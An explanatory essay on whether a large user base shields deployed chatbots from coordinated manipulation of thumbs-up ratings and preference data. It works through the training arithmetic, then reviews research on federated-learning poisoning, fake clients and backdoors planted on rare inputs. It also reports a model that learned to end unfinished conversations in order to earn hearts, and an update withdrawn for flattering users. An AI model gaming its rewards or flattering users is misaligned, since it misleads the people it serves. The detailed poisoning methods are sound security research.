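# Does a large user base protect a deployed AI model from manipulated feedback?

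## How user feedback changes a deployed model

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants keep changing the underlying language models after release, partly in response to user feedback. This feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices when they are occasionally asked to pick the better of two answers, and signals of use, such as whether a person continues a conversation or accepts suggested code. A provider that learns from its users also receives feedback from people who want to distort the model. A rating is hostile when someone gives it to change the model's behaviour rather than to report an opinion of the answer.

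People disagree about how much hostile ratings can harm a product with a very large user base. Some argue that the ratings of millions of ordinary users outweigh them. Critics reply that a campaign can target a narrow subject that has few honest ratings, and that averaging does not remove a bias many raters share. Both views depend on assumptions about what happens to a rating after a user submits it.

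### From the button to the training data

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet and clicks thumbs-up on the answer. The provider stores the click with the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a record for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. It contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user attached a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction.

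Much of the logged traffic is never used for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selects conversations for its role-playing characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software first removes material that fails privacy and safety checks, then groups prompts by similarity of meaning and discards near-duplicates. Finally, it limits each character to 3% of the conversations and requires at least 10% of the sample to be opening turns. If a provider treats rated conversations the same way, a thousand copies of one question about shoes are reduced to a few. This makes simple repetition less effective for a hostile rater, but it also removes some honest ratings on popular subjects.

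Han and colleagues filtered much less. They noticed that users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, and tried to screen out such data with a safety classifier. This helped only marginally, so they left the data largely as it was, including adversarial examples. However, they greatly increased the share of messages with hearts. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, but 100,000 of the one million messages in the training set had one, which is about a hundred times the rate in real traffic.

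### How ratings move the model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. Preference tuning trains the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. It can use the ratings directly or through an intermediate model.

The intermediate model is a reward model, which learns from ratings to give any answer a score. When the data are comparisons, the usual formula is the one that Nie and colleagues use, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

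P(users prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probability that a user picks A is one half when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by 2 points. Each time a user picks A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the change is larger when the reward model had given A a lower probability. If nine in ten raters pick A, its score settles about 2.2 points above B's, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. The arithmetic is simpler for single clicks, where the reward model learns to predict the chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up or a heart.

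The main model then writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards the high scorers. So the click on the shoe answer slightly changes the scores of all the answers the reward model treats as similar, as well as that answer's own score. The similar answers might be ones about shoes, ones that name a brand, or ones with a cheerful tone, and the rater cannot choose which.

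Direct methods do without the separate scorer. Write g(A) for the gain of answer A, meaning the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before the tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts gains where the reward model had scores:

P(users prefer A to B) = σ(β × (g(A) − g(B)))

Training adjusts the model until this formula fits the users' choices. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. DPO acts on the difference between A and B, so A becomes more likely relative to B, although both may lose probability to a third answer.

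DPO needs pairs, and a thumbs-up comes alone. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), named after the two psychologists, handles single ratings by comparing an answer's gain with a baseline z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy:

value of a thumbs-up on A = σ(β × (g(A) − z))

Training maximizes this value, which raises A's probability. For a thumbs-down, the two terms in the inner bracket swap, so training lowers the probability. This effect weakens once an answer has moved far from the baseline in either direction.

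Some products derive rewards from users' behaviour without asking for their opinion. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) illustrates its training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so the model learns to show nothing below that level. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

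Developers seldom train a chatbot on user feedback alone. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a reward model for helpfulness, built on paid annotators' judgements, had a weight of 0.7, and one for safety had a weight of 0.3. The reward model for users' heart reactions had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Nie and colleagues were more cautious because they found live user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They relied on annotators for the main reward and in the end used only two user signals, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the conversation continues, to help select example answers for training.

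Giving user feedback a small weight offers limited protection, because even a faint signal can decide which of two equally helpful and equally safe answers the model comes to favour, such as answers that recommend different shoes. Han and colleagues' design makes this easier, because each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. On the heart model's prompts, the reward was the predicted heart, and the only other constraint was a general penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

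### Testing and release

User feedback also helps companies decide whether to release a new version of a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the steps for ChatGPT in order: automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests, and then an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small number of users receive the new model while the company tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. Meta also runs A/B tests on its character models. Nie and colleagues typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, chose the users at random, and compared the two groups after seven days.

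Hostile ratings used in training change the model itself and can teach it something that no one at the company had thought to look for. In an A/B test, they can only influence which finished model the company chooses, and only if the hostile raters happen to be in the test group. However, an A/B test can miss a narrow change made in training because it judges a model by totals across all topics. A version that had learned to promote one brand of shoe would have nearly the same totals as one that had not.

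The same ratings are sometimes used both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting reward model to score ten successive versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the rate of hearts that live users later gave. The correlation was 0.95, and they propose using the score as a test for release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The score is easy to compute and evidently predicts hearts well, but a reward model trained on distorted ratings would also give high scores to a chatbot distorted by those ratings. OpenAI used thumbs data in training the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and thumbs data also counted in favour of releasing it. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

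A live test is a better safeguard against errors that the reward model makes on its own. The reward model trained on user traffic scored Nie and colleagues' twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%. In the live test, however, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

If the test goes well, everyone gets the new version. The interval between versions varies from hours to months. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the year after May 2024, and Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab model and collect the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported in March 2026 that Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, could change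 as often as every five hours, with automated evaluations before each release. Jain calls Cursor's practice unusual and says the norm elsewhere is one release every few months. Fast updates both help and hinder a hostile rater. Each update uses ratings only from people who were working in those few hours, so the rater has fewer honest users to outvote but also fewer to hide among, and the next batch of honest users can start to undo the damage the same day.

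### What a rater controls

A user decides what to ask and how to rate the reply. The model writes the reply, and the provider decides whether to train on the conversation, how much weight to give it and which training method to use. Someone who wants the chatbot to praise a certain shoe cannot write the model's reply themselves. The model has to produce the praise before the user can give it a thumbs-up.

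Users have some influence through the prompt, since they can ask for the sentence they want and then reward it. Whether this affects the answers to other people's innocent questions depends on how the training generalises. On Meta's character platform, users also write the character's instructions, which are part of the reward model's input, so they shape more of the training example than users of a plain chatbot do.

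### Mistakes, shared bias and hostile ratings

Users can give wrong ratings without meaning harm, through a slip of the thumb or a bad mood. These errors are random, so they don't consistently favor one kind of answer. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of answer pairs. They trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's verdict picked at random. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the first model was right 70.86% of the time and the second 70.96%, compared with 66.84% without the training. The annotators were paid and were judging how engaging an answer was, which is inherently subjective, but their ordinary disagreement did almost no damage.

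Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction. Users in Han and colleagues' study tended to leave a heart when saying goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Although no one had campaigned for the change, the model trained most strongly to earn hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72% before, and sometimes tried to end conversations that the user had not finished.

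Hostile ratings are deliberate and directed, and the people who give them vary in means and purpose. A lone vandal clicks thumbs-down on good answers out of spite or boredom. Because these ratings have no consistent target, they are hard to tell from random error. A person with a narrow aim, say an employee of a shoe company, rates only answers about running shoes and always in the same direction. An organised group, made up of many real people or a few people with many fake accounts, pursues a narrow aim with more ratings. The line between hostile and honest ratings is not sharp. Members of a political movement who mark down every answer they sincerely dislike are giving honest ratings, even if somebody urged them to, and the AI company's logs would contain the same clicks if the ratings were insincere.

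### How many people rate

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 1.2 billion in September 2026, in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. In mid-2025, users sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

Users rate very few messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant, Cider Chat, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and those ratings came from 2% of the conversations. On Meta AI, 0.1% of messages receive a heart. OpenAI does not give a rate for ChatGPT in its accounts of its updates. If the rate were between 0.1% and 0.6%, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would still yield 2.5 to 15 million ratings, spread over every subject that people ask about.

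The users who rate answers are also not a representative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that users choose whether to click the thumbs buttons, and may do so mostly when an answer is notably good or bad. A hostile rating is therefore diluted only by the ratings of a small, unrepresentative minority, however many people use the product.

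The numbers can be even smaller in a release test. Han and colleagues gave each version of their chatbot a million prompts. At the base rate of 0.1%, the baseline would get about a thousand hearts. The milder of their two tuned versions beat it by 9.7%, or about 97 hearts, which is enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

Much of the information needed to answer the question for a particular product is not public. OpenAI's two statements on the GPT-4o update don't give the weights of its reward signals, the number of ratings or the size of the test group. Neither those statements nor Cursor's two posts mention any check for coordinated raters or fake accounts, though a company with such checks has good reason not to disclose them. Nie and colleagues list their main sampling limits in some detail, and the list includes a cap on how much any one character can contribute but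 no cap for any one user.

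## The case that scale dilutes manipulation

The argument from dilution is that a large user base protects a model because, when a provider averages its users' ratings, each one counts for less as the number of ratings grows. If someone clicks thumbs-up a thousand times to get a chatbot to recommend a certain running shoe, those clicks have far less effect among a million honest ratings than among ten thousand. The provider doesn't need to know which ratings are hostile, because the honest ones outweigh them.

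### The arithmetic

Suppose n honest users rate an answer and a share p of them approve. Then m hostile ratings arrive, all of them approvals. The average was p, and it is now (np + m) / (n + m). The difference is

shift = m(1 − p) / (n + m)

If a model has a million honest ratings and 60% of them are approvals, adding a thousand hostile approvals raises the approval rate by 0.04 percentage points. That is less than the standard error, the typical distance between the average of a random sample and the true value, which is 0.05 points here. The approval rate in a second million honest ratings would typically differ from the first by about 0.07 points.

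The campaign would barely change a reward model either. If 600,000 users pick A and 400,000 pick B when choosing between two answers about shoes, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score 0.405 points above B's. A thousand hostile choices of B would cut that lead to 0.403, and erasing it would take 200,000.

This protection grows with the user base as long as the number of hostile ratings stays fixed. Against ten million honest ratings, the same thousand approvals shift the average by 0.004 percentage points, about a quarter of the standard error. Attackers also need proportionally more ratings to produce a given effect. Moving approval from 60% to 61% takes about 26,000 hostile ratings against a million honest ones, and about 260,000 against ten million.

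The benefit of growth disappears if hostile ratings increase in step with honest ones. The hostile share of all ratings, h, then stays fixed, and the formula for the shift reduces to h(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the number of ratings. At a hostile share of 1%, the shift is 0.4 points whether the provider has a million ratings or a hundred million. With the larger pool, random error falls from 0.05 points to 0.005, so the provider becomes more confident in a figure that is still wrong by 0.4 points.

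Whether the number of hostile ratings grows with the user base depends on the attacker. An employee of a shoe company has the same amount of free time to submit ratings however many people use the chatbot, so the number is roughly fixed. Supporters of a political cause who rate answers to help it are part of the user base, so their number probably grows with it. A group that pays for ratings falls somewhere in between. If the product's ratings and readers both increase tenfold, the group must pay ten times as much for the same shift, but it also reaches ten times as many people, so its cost per reader stays the same.

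The example of 60% approval also slightly overstates how much scale protects the model. Hostile approvals have more effect on an unpopular answer, because fewer of them duplicate what honest users would have clicked. At 5% approval, a thousand hostile approvals raise the average by 0.095 points, more than four times the standard error, although an answer with 5.1% approval is still a poor one. Also, n counts only honest ratings that bear on the same behaviour, so a million ratings of recipes do not dilute a campaign to manipulate answers about shoes.

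### Who holds the view

Researchers who mention the dilution argument tend to attribute it to other people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a paper from MIT, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) list and dispute three reasons why tuning models on user feedback "has been widely viewed as a low-risk intervention". First, people assume that pooling many users' preferences dilutes any single user's malicious input. Second, past research suggests that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge. Third, users can rate responses but cannot write them.

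They cite a 2025 OpenAI source for the claim that the view is widespread. They use the same citation for a remark about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, so the source is probably one of OpenAI's two posts about the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Neither post contains the dilution argument or mentions hostile raters. In the April post, OpenAI describes the size of ChatGPT's audience as a difficulty, because no single default personality can suit so many people. In the May post, OpenAI is more critical of user feedback, and writes that the update's changes, including its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. People at OpenAI may well believe that scale protects ChatGPT, but these posts are not evidence that they do.

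### Evidence from keyboards and phones

The best evidence for dilution comes from federated learning, which trains one shared model across many users' devices. Google uses it to improve next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to a small random selection of phones, known as clients. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns the resulting change. The server then averages the changes and applies the average to the shared model. As with user feedback, the updates come from people the company doesn't know, any of whom could be hostile.

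*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, examined how much damage attackers could do in a real product. It argues that earlier research assumed attackers were far too powerful. The leading attack papers assumed that an attacker could control up to 25% of clients, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

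Buying phones for about $25 each and breaking into their operating systems would cost an attacker more than $6 billion at this scale. Taking over other people's phones is no easier, because the attacker would have to avoid antimalware software and might need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with that much access could also use it for bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues think a more plausible way to reach double-digit percentages is through an insider at the company that makes the app, but that person could probably control the server as well.

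The proposed limits are much lower and depend on the method of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker feeds false data to an app that otherwise works normally, and might manage this on 0.1% of clients. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and rewrites the update it sends, which is harder, so the limit is 0.01%. These limits are informed guesses based on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not on counts of compromised phones.

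The researchers then simulated attacks at these levels on three standard classification tasks. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters, which they divided among 34,000 simulated clients. CIFAR10 contains small photographs, divided among 1,000, and Purchase contains shopping records, divided among 5,000. The attackers tried to make the model worse at everything. With plain averaging and no other defence, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

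| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered performance by at most 2 points. Model poisoning lowered it by 4 to 10, a serious loss for a commercial product but much less than theorists had predicted. Earlier researchers had claimed that a single compromised client could stop a model trained by plain averaging from learning at all.

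The FEMNIST figures need some caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. A later section puts the loss from data poisoning at about 5 points and the loss from model poisoning at about 2, the reverse of the order in the introduction. The simulations also involve very few attackers. For CIFAR10, 0.1% of clients is a single client, and 0.01% is a tenth of one. Applying these results to a billion phones is a large extrapolation.

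Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested a second arrangement, which looks more like a chatbot company. A few dozen institutions, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together on data from their own customers. Customers supply this data much as chatbot users supply clicks, and the researchers assumed that nobody checks it. Data poisoning had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the hostile customers were spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few. The researchers attribute this to the very large number of honest users offsetting the few hostile ones, which is the dilution argument.

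### What kept the losses small

On phones, dilution is only part of the explanation. Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly credit how the server selects clients. In the FEMNIST simulation, it picked 50 of the 34,000 clients in each round. If 0.1% of clients are hostile, only about one round in twenty includes any of them. At 0.01%, it is one round in two hundred, or two or three rounds in a training run of 500.

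Averaging offers little protection in the remaining rounds. A model poisoner can multiply an update by a number as large as 10²⁰, which far outweighs the other 49 contributions. According to the paper, a single such client stops all further learning under plain averaging. The reported losses are modest partly because the paper scores each run by the highest accuracy the model reaches, so a model that collapsed halfway through training would still keep its best score from before the collapse.

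Cao and Gong (2022) object in *MPAF* that security depends on the worst case, and that an attacker whom the server selects near the end of training can ruin the finished model, even if such a selection is rare. A company that tests every version and keeps the best one could go back to an earlier model, but then testing would have protected the model, and the size of the user base would have contributed little.

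Selection also protects less as rounds get bigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that real systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, if 0.01% of clients are hostile, about 39% of rounds would include at least one. They acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning under plain averaging. However, when the server limited the size of each update, which takes little computation, accuracy losses fell to one percentage point or less at realistic levels of attack.

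A rater cannot multiply a click by 10²⁰, because each rating has a fixed size. Hostile raters are therefore closer to data poisoners, who can gain influence only by supplying more false data. In their main tests of plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each hostile FEMNIST client 20,000 mislabelled examples, while honest clients had about 20. The researchers consider 100 times the honest average a more realistic maximum. Within that limit, data poisoning had negligible effects on FEMNIST and CIFAR10 even when 1% of clients were hostile. They conclude that capping the data each client contributes is a simple and highly effective defence.

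A similar cap may matter even more for ratings, because most users give so few. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's users are hostile, chat as much as everyone else, and rate every reply. If honest users rate 0.6% of replies, as on Cider Chat, the hostile users supply 14% of all ratings. If honest users rate only 0.1%, the rate of hearts on Meta AI, the hostile users supply half. Limiting ratings per account would reduce these shares, but they would stay above 0.1% if many honest users never rate anything.

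The study barely addresses the main worry about user feedback, because its attackers wanted to lower accuracy across the board. Someone promoting a shoe wants the chatbot to stay good at everything else, so that people keep trusting it. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor even in systems with advanced defences. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. For a product with a billion users, even 0.1% is a million devices, and the study doesn't address what that many devices could achieve with one narrow shared aim.

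### Replies to the 2021 study

Critics mostly dispute how many clients an attacker can control. Cao and Gong agree that taking over a large share of genuine phones would cost too much, but point out that an attacker can add fake ones instead. Free software can imitate an Android device, and one computer can run many copies of it.

A fake client, such as an invented phone, has no genuine data to work from, so Cao and Gong designed an attack that needs none. The attacker picks a useless model with random settings. In every round, each fake client sends an update that points from the current model towards the useless one, multiplied by a large number. Two simpler attacks, one that sent random noise and one that reversed the model's latest change, did little against a trimmed mean, an aggregation rule that discards the most extreme values before averaging. Cao and Gong suspect that the updates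 in these simpler attacks pointed in different directions from round to round and cancelled out, while updates towards a fixed target add up. Ratings behave similarly, since careless clicks tend to offset one another and a campaign's clicks do not.

Cao and Gong started with 1,000 genuine clients and added fake ones. Under plain averaging, adding fake clients equal to 1% of the genuine ones reduced the model to random guessing. With a trimmed mean, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32% when they added 10% and by 49% when they added 25%.

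However, even 1% is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning and a hundred times their limit for model poisoning. For Gboard, it would mean ten million fake phones. Cao and Gong dispute the 2021 study's premise that only a tiny share of participants is hostile, but they don't show that such a small share does more damage than the study reported. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) shares Cao and Gong's premise and suggests that an attacker could use a laptop to simulate phones and join a system such as Google's next-word prediction.

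In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) claim to overturn the 2021 study's conclusion under that study's own assumptions. Their hostile clients use only correctly labelled data, but they choose examples that the model finds difficult, so that it learns them at the expense of its general ability. A rater could do something similar by giving only sincere ratings but carefully choosing which answers to rate, and a search for false ratings would not catch them.

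The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 by up to 19.3 points under plain averaging, but the conditions differed from those in the 2021 study. Liu and colleagues credit that study with a list of realistic settings that lets an attacker control 10% of clients, whereas its original limit for data poisoning is 0.1%. Liu and colleagues used 100 clients in their experiments, 5 or 10 of them hostile, and with 5 the loss was less than half as large. The paper shows that a few clients can seriously harm a small system without any false data, but it doesn't overturn the findings about large systems.

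*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which shares an author with the 2021 paper, describes a field split into two camps. One studies attackers who take over less than 1% of genuine clients, and the other studies attackers who add more than 10% in fake ones. The paper argues that nobody can add that many fake clients to well-protected systems such as Gboard or Apple's Siri, but accepts that it may be possible in systems built on third-party software.

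They also found that an attacker can combine the two approaches cheaply. The attacker takes over a few genuine devices, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to fake clients so that their updates do more harm. The researchers tested this on CIFAR10 with a server that took the median of the updates. They assumed that controlling a hacked device costs $1 and that one device in a hundred runs the right app. When 20% of clients were hostile, an attack using only genuine devices cut accuracy to 10.6% and cost $20,000. Fake clients alone cut it to 32.8% for $251, and one genuine device with 249 fake clients cut it to 13.3% for $250.

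These low prices are for a system with 1,000 clients, and the cost of an attack grows with the number of honest users, as the averaging formula implies. In a system with a billion genuine clients, an attacker would need about 111 million fake clients to make up 10% of the total, or $111 million at the same price. A million fake clients, roughly the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues treat as the realistic maximum for data poisoning, would cost $1 million, which a company or government with a strong enough motive could afford.

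Mozaffari and colleagues left plain averaging out of their tests because they considered it known that a single malicious client can defeat it. Three years earlier, Houmansadr and his co-authors had called that belief incorrect for large systems. The two positions can be reconciled because attackers took part much more often in the later experiments. The 2024 experiments selected 25 clients per round and made at least 5% of clients hostile, so at least about 72% of rounds would have included an attacker. In the 2021 simulations, the great majority of rounds included none when the share of hostile clients was realistic.

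The remaining disagreement is about whether fake clients can get in at all. Mozaffari and colleagues cite the 2021 study for the claim that fake clients cannot enter Gboard or Siri in large numbers. That study argues that running a large network of hijacked phones would be expensive, but it assumes without argument that companies keep fake accounts out. It adds that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its security checks before it deploys federated learning.

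## The case that targeted campaigns survive averaging

Under the dilution argument, every honest rating counts as protection. Critics object that an honest rating offsets a hostile one only if both concern the same behaviour, and a product with millions of ratings may have very few honest ones on any particular subject.

### The arithmetic of a narrow subject

The earlier product had a million honest ratings, of which 60% were approvals. Suppose that all thousand hostile approvals go to answers recommending one little-known running shoe, and that only 200 honest users have rated such answers, with 120 of them, also 60%, approving. The campaign raises approval of those answers to 1,120 out of 1,200, or 93%. Approval across all subjects rises from 60% to 60.04%, so a company that watches only the total would see nothing unusual.

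The result depends heavily on how many honest ratings the subject has:

| Honest ratings on the subject, 60% of them approvals | Approval after 1,000 hostile approvals |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 60.04% |
| 10,000 | 63.6% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 200 | 93.3% |

A reward model trained on comparisons would shift just as sharply. If 120 honest users pick answer A and 80 pick B, A's score settles about 0.4 points above B's. If attackers then choose B a thousand times, B's score ends up 2.2 points above A's.

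These figures assume that ratings of other products have no influence on answers about this shoe, which is the worst case for the provider. A reward model gives similar scores to answers it treats as similar, so ratings of other footwear probably have some influence. Suppose there are 50,000 such ratings, also 60% approvals, and each has a tenth of the influence of a rating of this shoe. Together they have as much influence as 5,000 competing ratings of this shoe, and the campaign raises approval only to 66%.

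Discarding near-duplicate prompts from the training data, as Meta does, would weaken a campaign that repeats one question, but it would do less against a thousand people who each asked in their own words.

### Competition within a training window

Frequent updates further reduce the number of honest ratings that compete with a campaign. Suppose 200 honest ratings arrive evenly over 30 days. If the provider trains once on the whole month, all 200 compete with the campaign. If it trains every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, each window contains only one or two honest ratings. Ten hostile approvals in a single window would outnumber them by about seven to one on average.

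However, outnumbering honest users in one window doesn't guarantee a large effect. Ten ratings in a batch of many thousands barely move a model. And if each rating pushes the model by a fixed amount, a month of small updates adds up to roughly the same change as one large update.

Short windows help an attacker more when the provider gives extra weight to rare signals, as Meta did when it raised the share of messages with hearts about a hundredfold. They also help when the damage occurs before anyone can correct it, such as in the days around a product launch. Correction is slow on a subject that few people rate, because each later window adds only one or two honest ratings.

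### Why unrelated ratings may not interfere

An approval rate is a single number, so every rating dilutes the others. But a neural network can give different answers to different questions, so it may learn to praise one shoe without changing its answers about recipes. Whether a million recipe ratings would hinder that depends on how much the training steps for the two subjects overlap.

Each training example has a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on it. The example's gradient is a list that gives, for every parameter in the model, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training on example A moves the model a small step, of size η, against A's gradient. The effect on another example, B, is approximately

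change in B's loss = −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on A also improves the model on B. If it is negative, training on A makes the model worse on B, and if it is close to zero, performance on B hardly changes.

Two long random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. With a million parameters, their typical overlap is about a thousandth of the maximum. This is a reason to expect little interference in a large model, but real gradients are not random. Ratings that reward a cheerful tone push the model in similar directions whatever the subject. Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions to say goodbye, and it then did so in unfinished conversations too.

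*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves that changing the weights of a single layer can sometimes change a network's answers on chosen inputs without affecting its answers on others. If x is the list of numbers that enters the layer for a given input, and Δ is the change in the weights, then Δx is the change in the layer's output. This must be zero for every ordinary input and, for every targeted input, must equal whatever change produces the wrong answer.

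Such a Δ exists under two conditions. First, small alterations to the targeted inputs must already be enough to fool the original model. Second, no input's list may be a weighted sum of the other inputs' lists. The second condition requires at least as many numbers entering the layer as there are examples, which would not normally be true of a chatbot trained on millions of ratings. The theorem also proves only that Δ exists, and ordinary training on hostile data might not find it.

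Experiments in the same paper give this some practical support. Wang and colleagues found that larger networks were easier to backdoor than smaller ones, which suggests that spare capacity lets a model store an exception without giving up much else. Shrinking the network made the attack harder but also made the model worse at its ordinary task. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover how feedback on unrelated subjects interacts in a large chatbot, so it is still an assumption that the effects there are nearly independent.

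### Rare inputs in federated learning

Wang and colleagues were responding to doubts about whether anyone could plant a backdoor in a federated system. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had shown that an attacker could replace the shared model by sending a greatly enlarged update. According to Wang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found a year later that simple measures, such as limiting the size of each update and adding a little random noise, largely stopped this attack. Attackers who only supplied false data had also done poorly, because the server averaged their updates with those of many honest clients.

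The new idea was to target inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but that honest clients rarely have. Honest training then does little to correct the error. The researchers tried this on five tasks:

| Task | Simulated clients | Rare input | Error the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
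| Large photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unfavourable word, such as "rude" |

Hostile clients controlled only their own training data in the simpler version of the attack, and also the update they sent to the server in the stronger version. Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoors form across these tasks when 0.5% to 1% of clients are hostile. They plot success over training and give no overall rate. With fewer attackers, the backdoor took longer to form but still did if training went on long enough.

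A share of 0.5% is one client in 200, but for a keyboard on a billion phones it would be five million. It is also five times the share that the 2021 federated-learning study considered realistic for data poisoning. The experiments show that a small group is much more effective when its aim is narrow, but not that a group as small as that study considered realistic could succeed.

The researchers also tested how much competing data matters by giving some honest clients the rare examples with correct labels. As the honest clients' share of these examples rose from 0% to 50% to 90%, the attack weakened on all five tasks. At 50% it was still fairly strong, although a tie would be expected from counting examples alone. One possible reason is that the attacker's examples were concentrated in a single client's data and dominated its update, while the honest ones were scattered among many clients.

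Five defences had mixed results. In the tests on small photographs and tweets, the attacker was one of ten clients in every tenth round, and so supplied 1% of all updates. Limiting the size of updates slowed the data-only attack but did not stop it. The same was true of the geometric median, which combines updates by finding a central point among them and giving less influence to those far away.

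A rule called Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others, blocked the data-only attack in both tasks. Multi-Krum, which keeps several such updates, blocked it for photographs but not for tweets. Attackers who controlled their own updates could get past all the defences by staying close to what honest clients sent. Krum sometimes made this attack stronger, because when it selected the hostile update, it discarded all the others. Adding enough noise to the model could prevent the backdoor, but it made the model somewhat less accurate.

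The defences that worked also discarded honest data about rare subjects. When the researchers gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum did so only occasionally, when several of these clients happened to appear in the same round. A filter that rejects unusual contributions can remove the data that would compete with a narrow campaign.

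Chatbot raters have less control than even the data-only attackers, who chose both the input and its label.

More recent work has moved from rare inputs to natural-looking cues. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, Purdue University, 2026) tests such cues on two systems, one trained to recognise hair colour and the other to read traffic signs. The attackers wanted the first to label anyone in sunglasses as black-haired, and the second to misread a stop sign with a small blue hat above it. They controlled two of eight clients and could alter both the data and the training on those clients. The attack succeeded on 59.8% to 100% of test images with the cue, across five aggregation rules that included plain averaging and defences designed against backdoors.

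The traffic-sign system illustrates how little a targeted attack may reduce a model's ordinary accuracy. Under plain averaging, the system misread every stop sign with the hat but read 97.4% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 96.8% for a system trained by the six honest clients alone. However, the attackers made up a quarter of all clients and took part in every round, and their success fell as their share fell. Herath and colleagues show that attacks using natural cues can survive modern defences, but their results are weak evidence about a product in which one client in a thousand is hostile.

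### How a small group can control an unusual signal

A theorem from outside the security literature relates a group's success to how unusual its target is. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) is motivated by gig workers who want to influence the platform that ranks them. The workers agree to add a signal to their data, such as an unusual formatting mark in a résumé, and to attach the label they want the platform to associate with it. The platform then trains a classifier on everyone's data.

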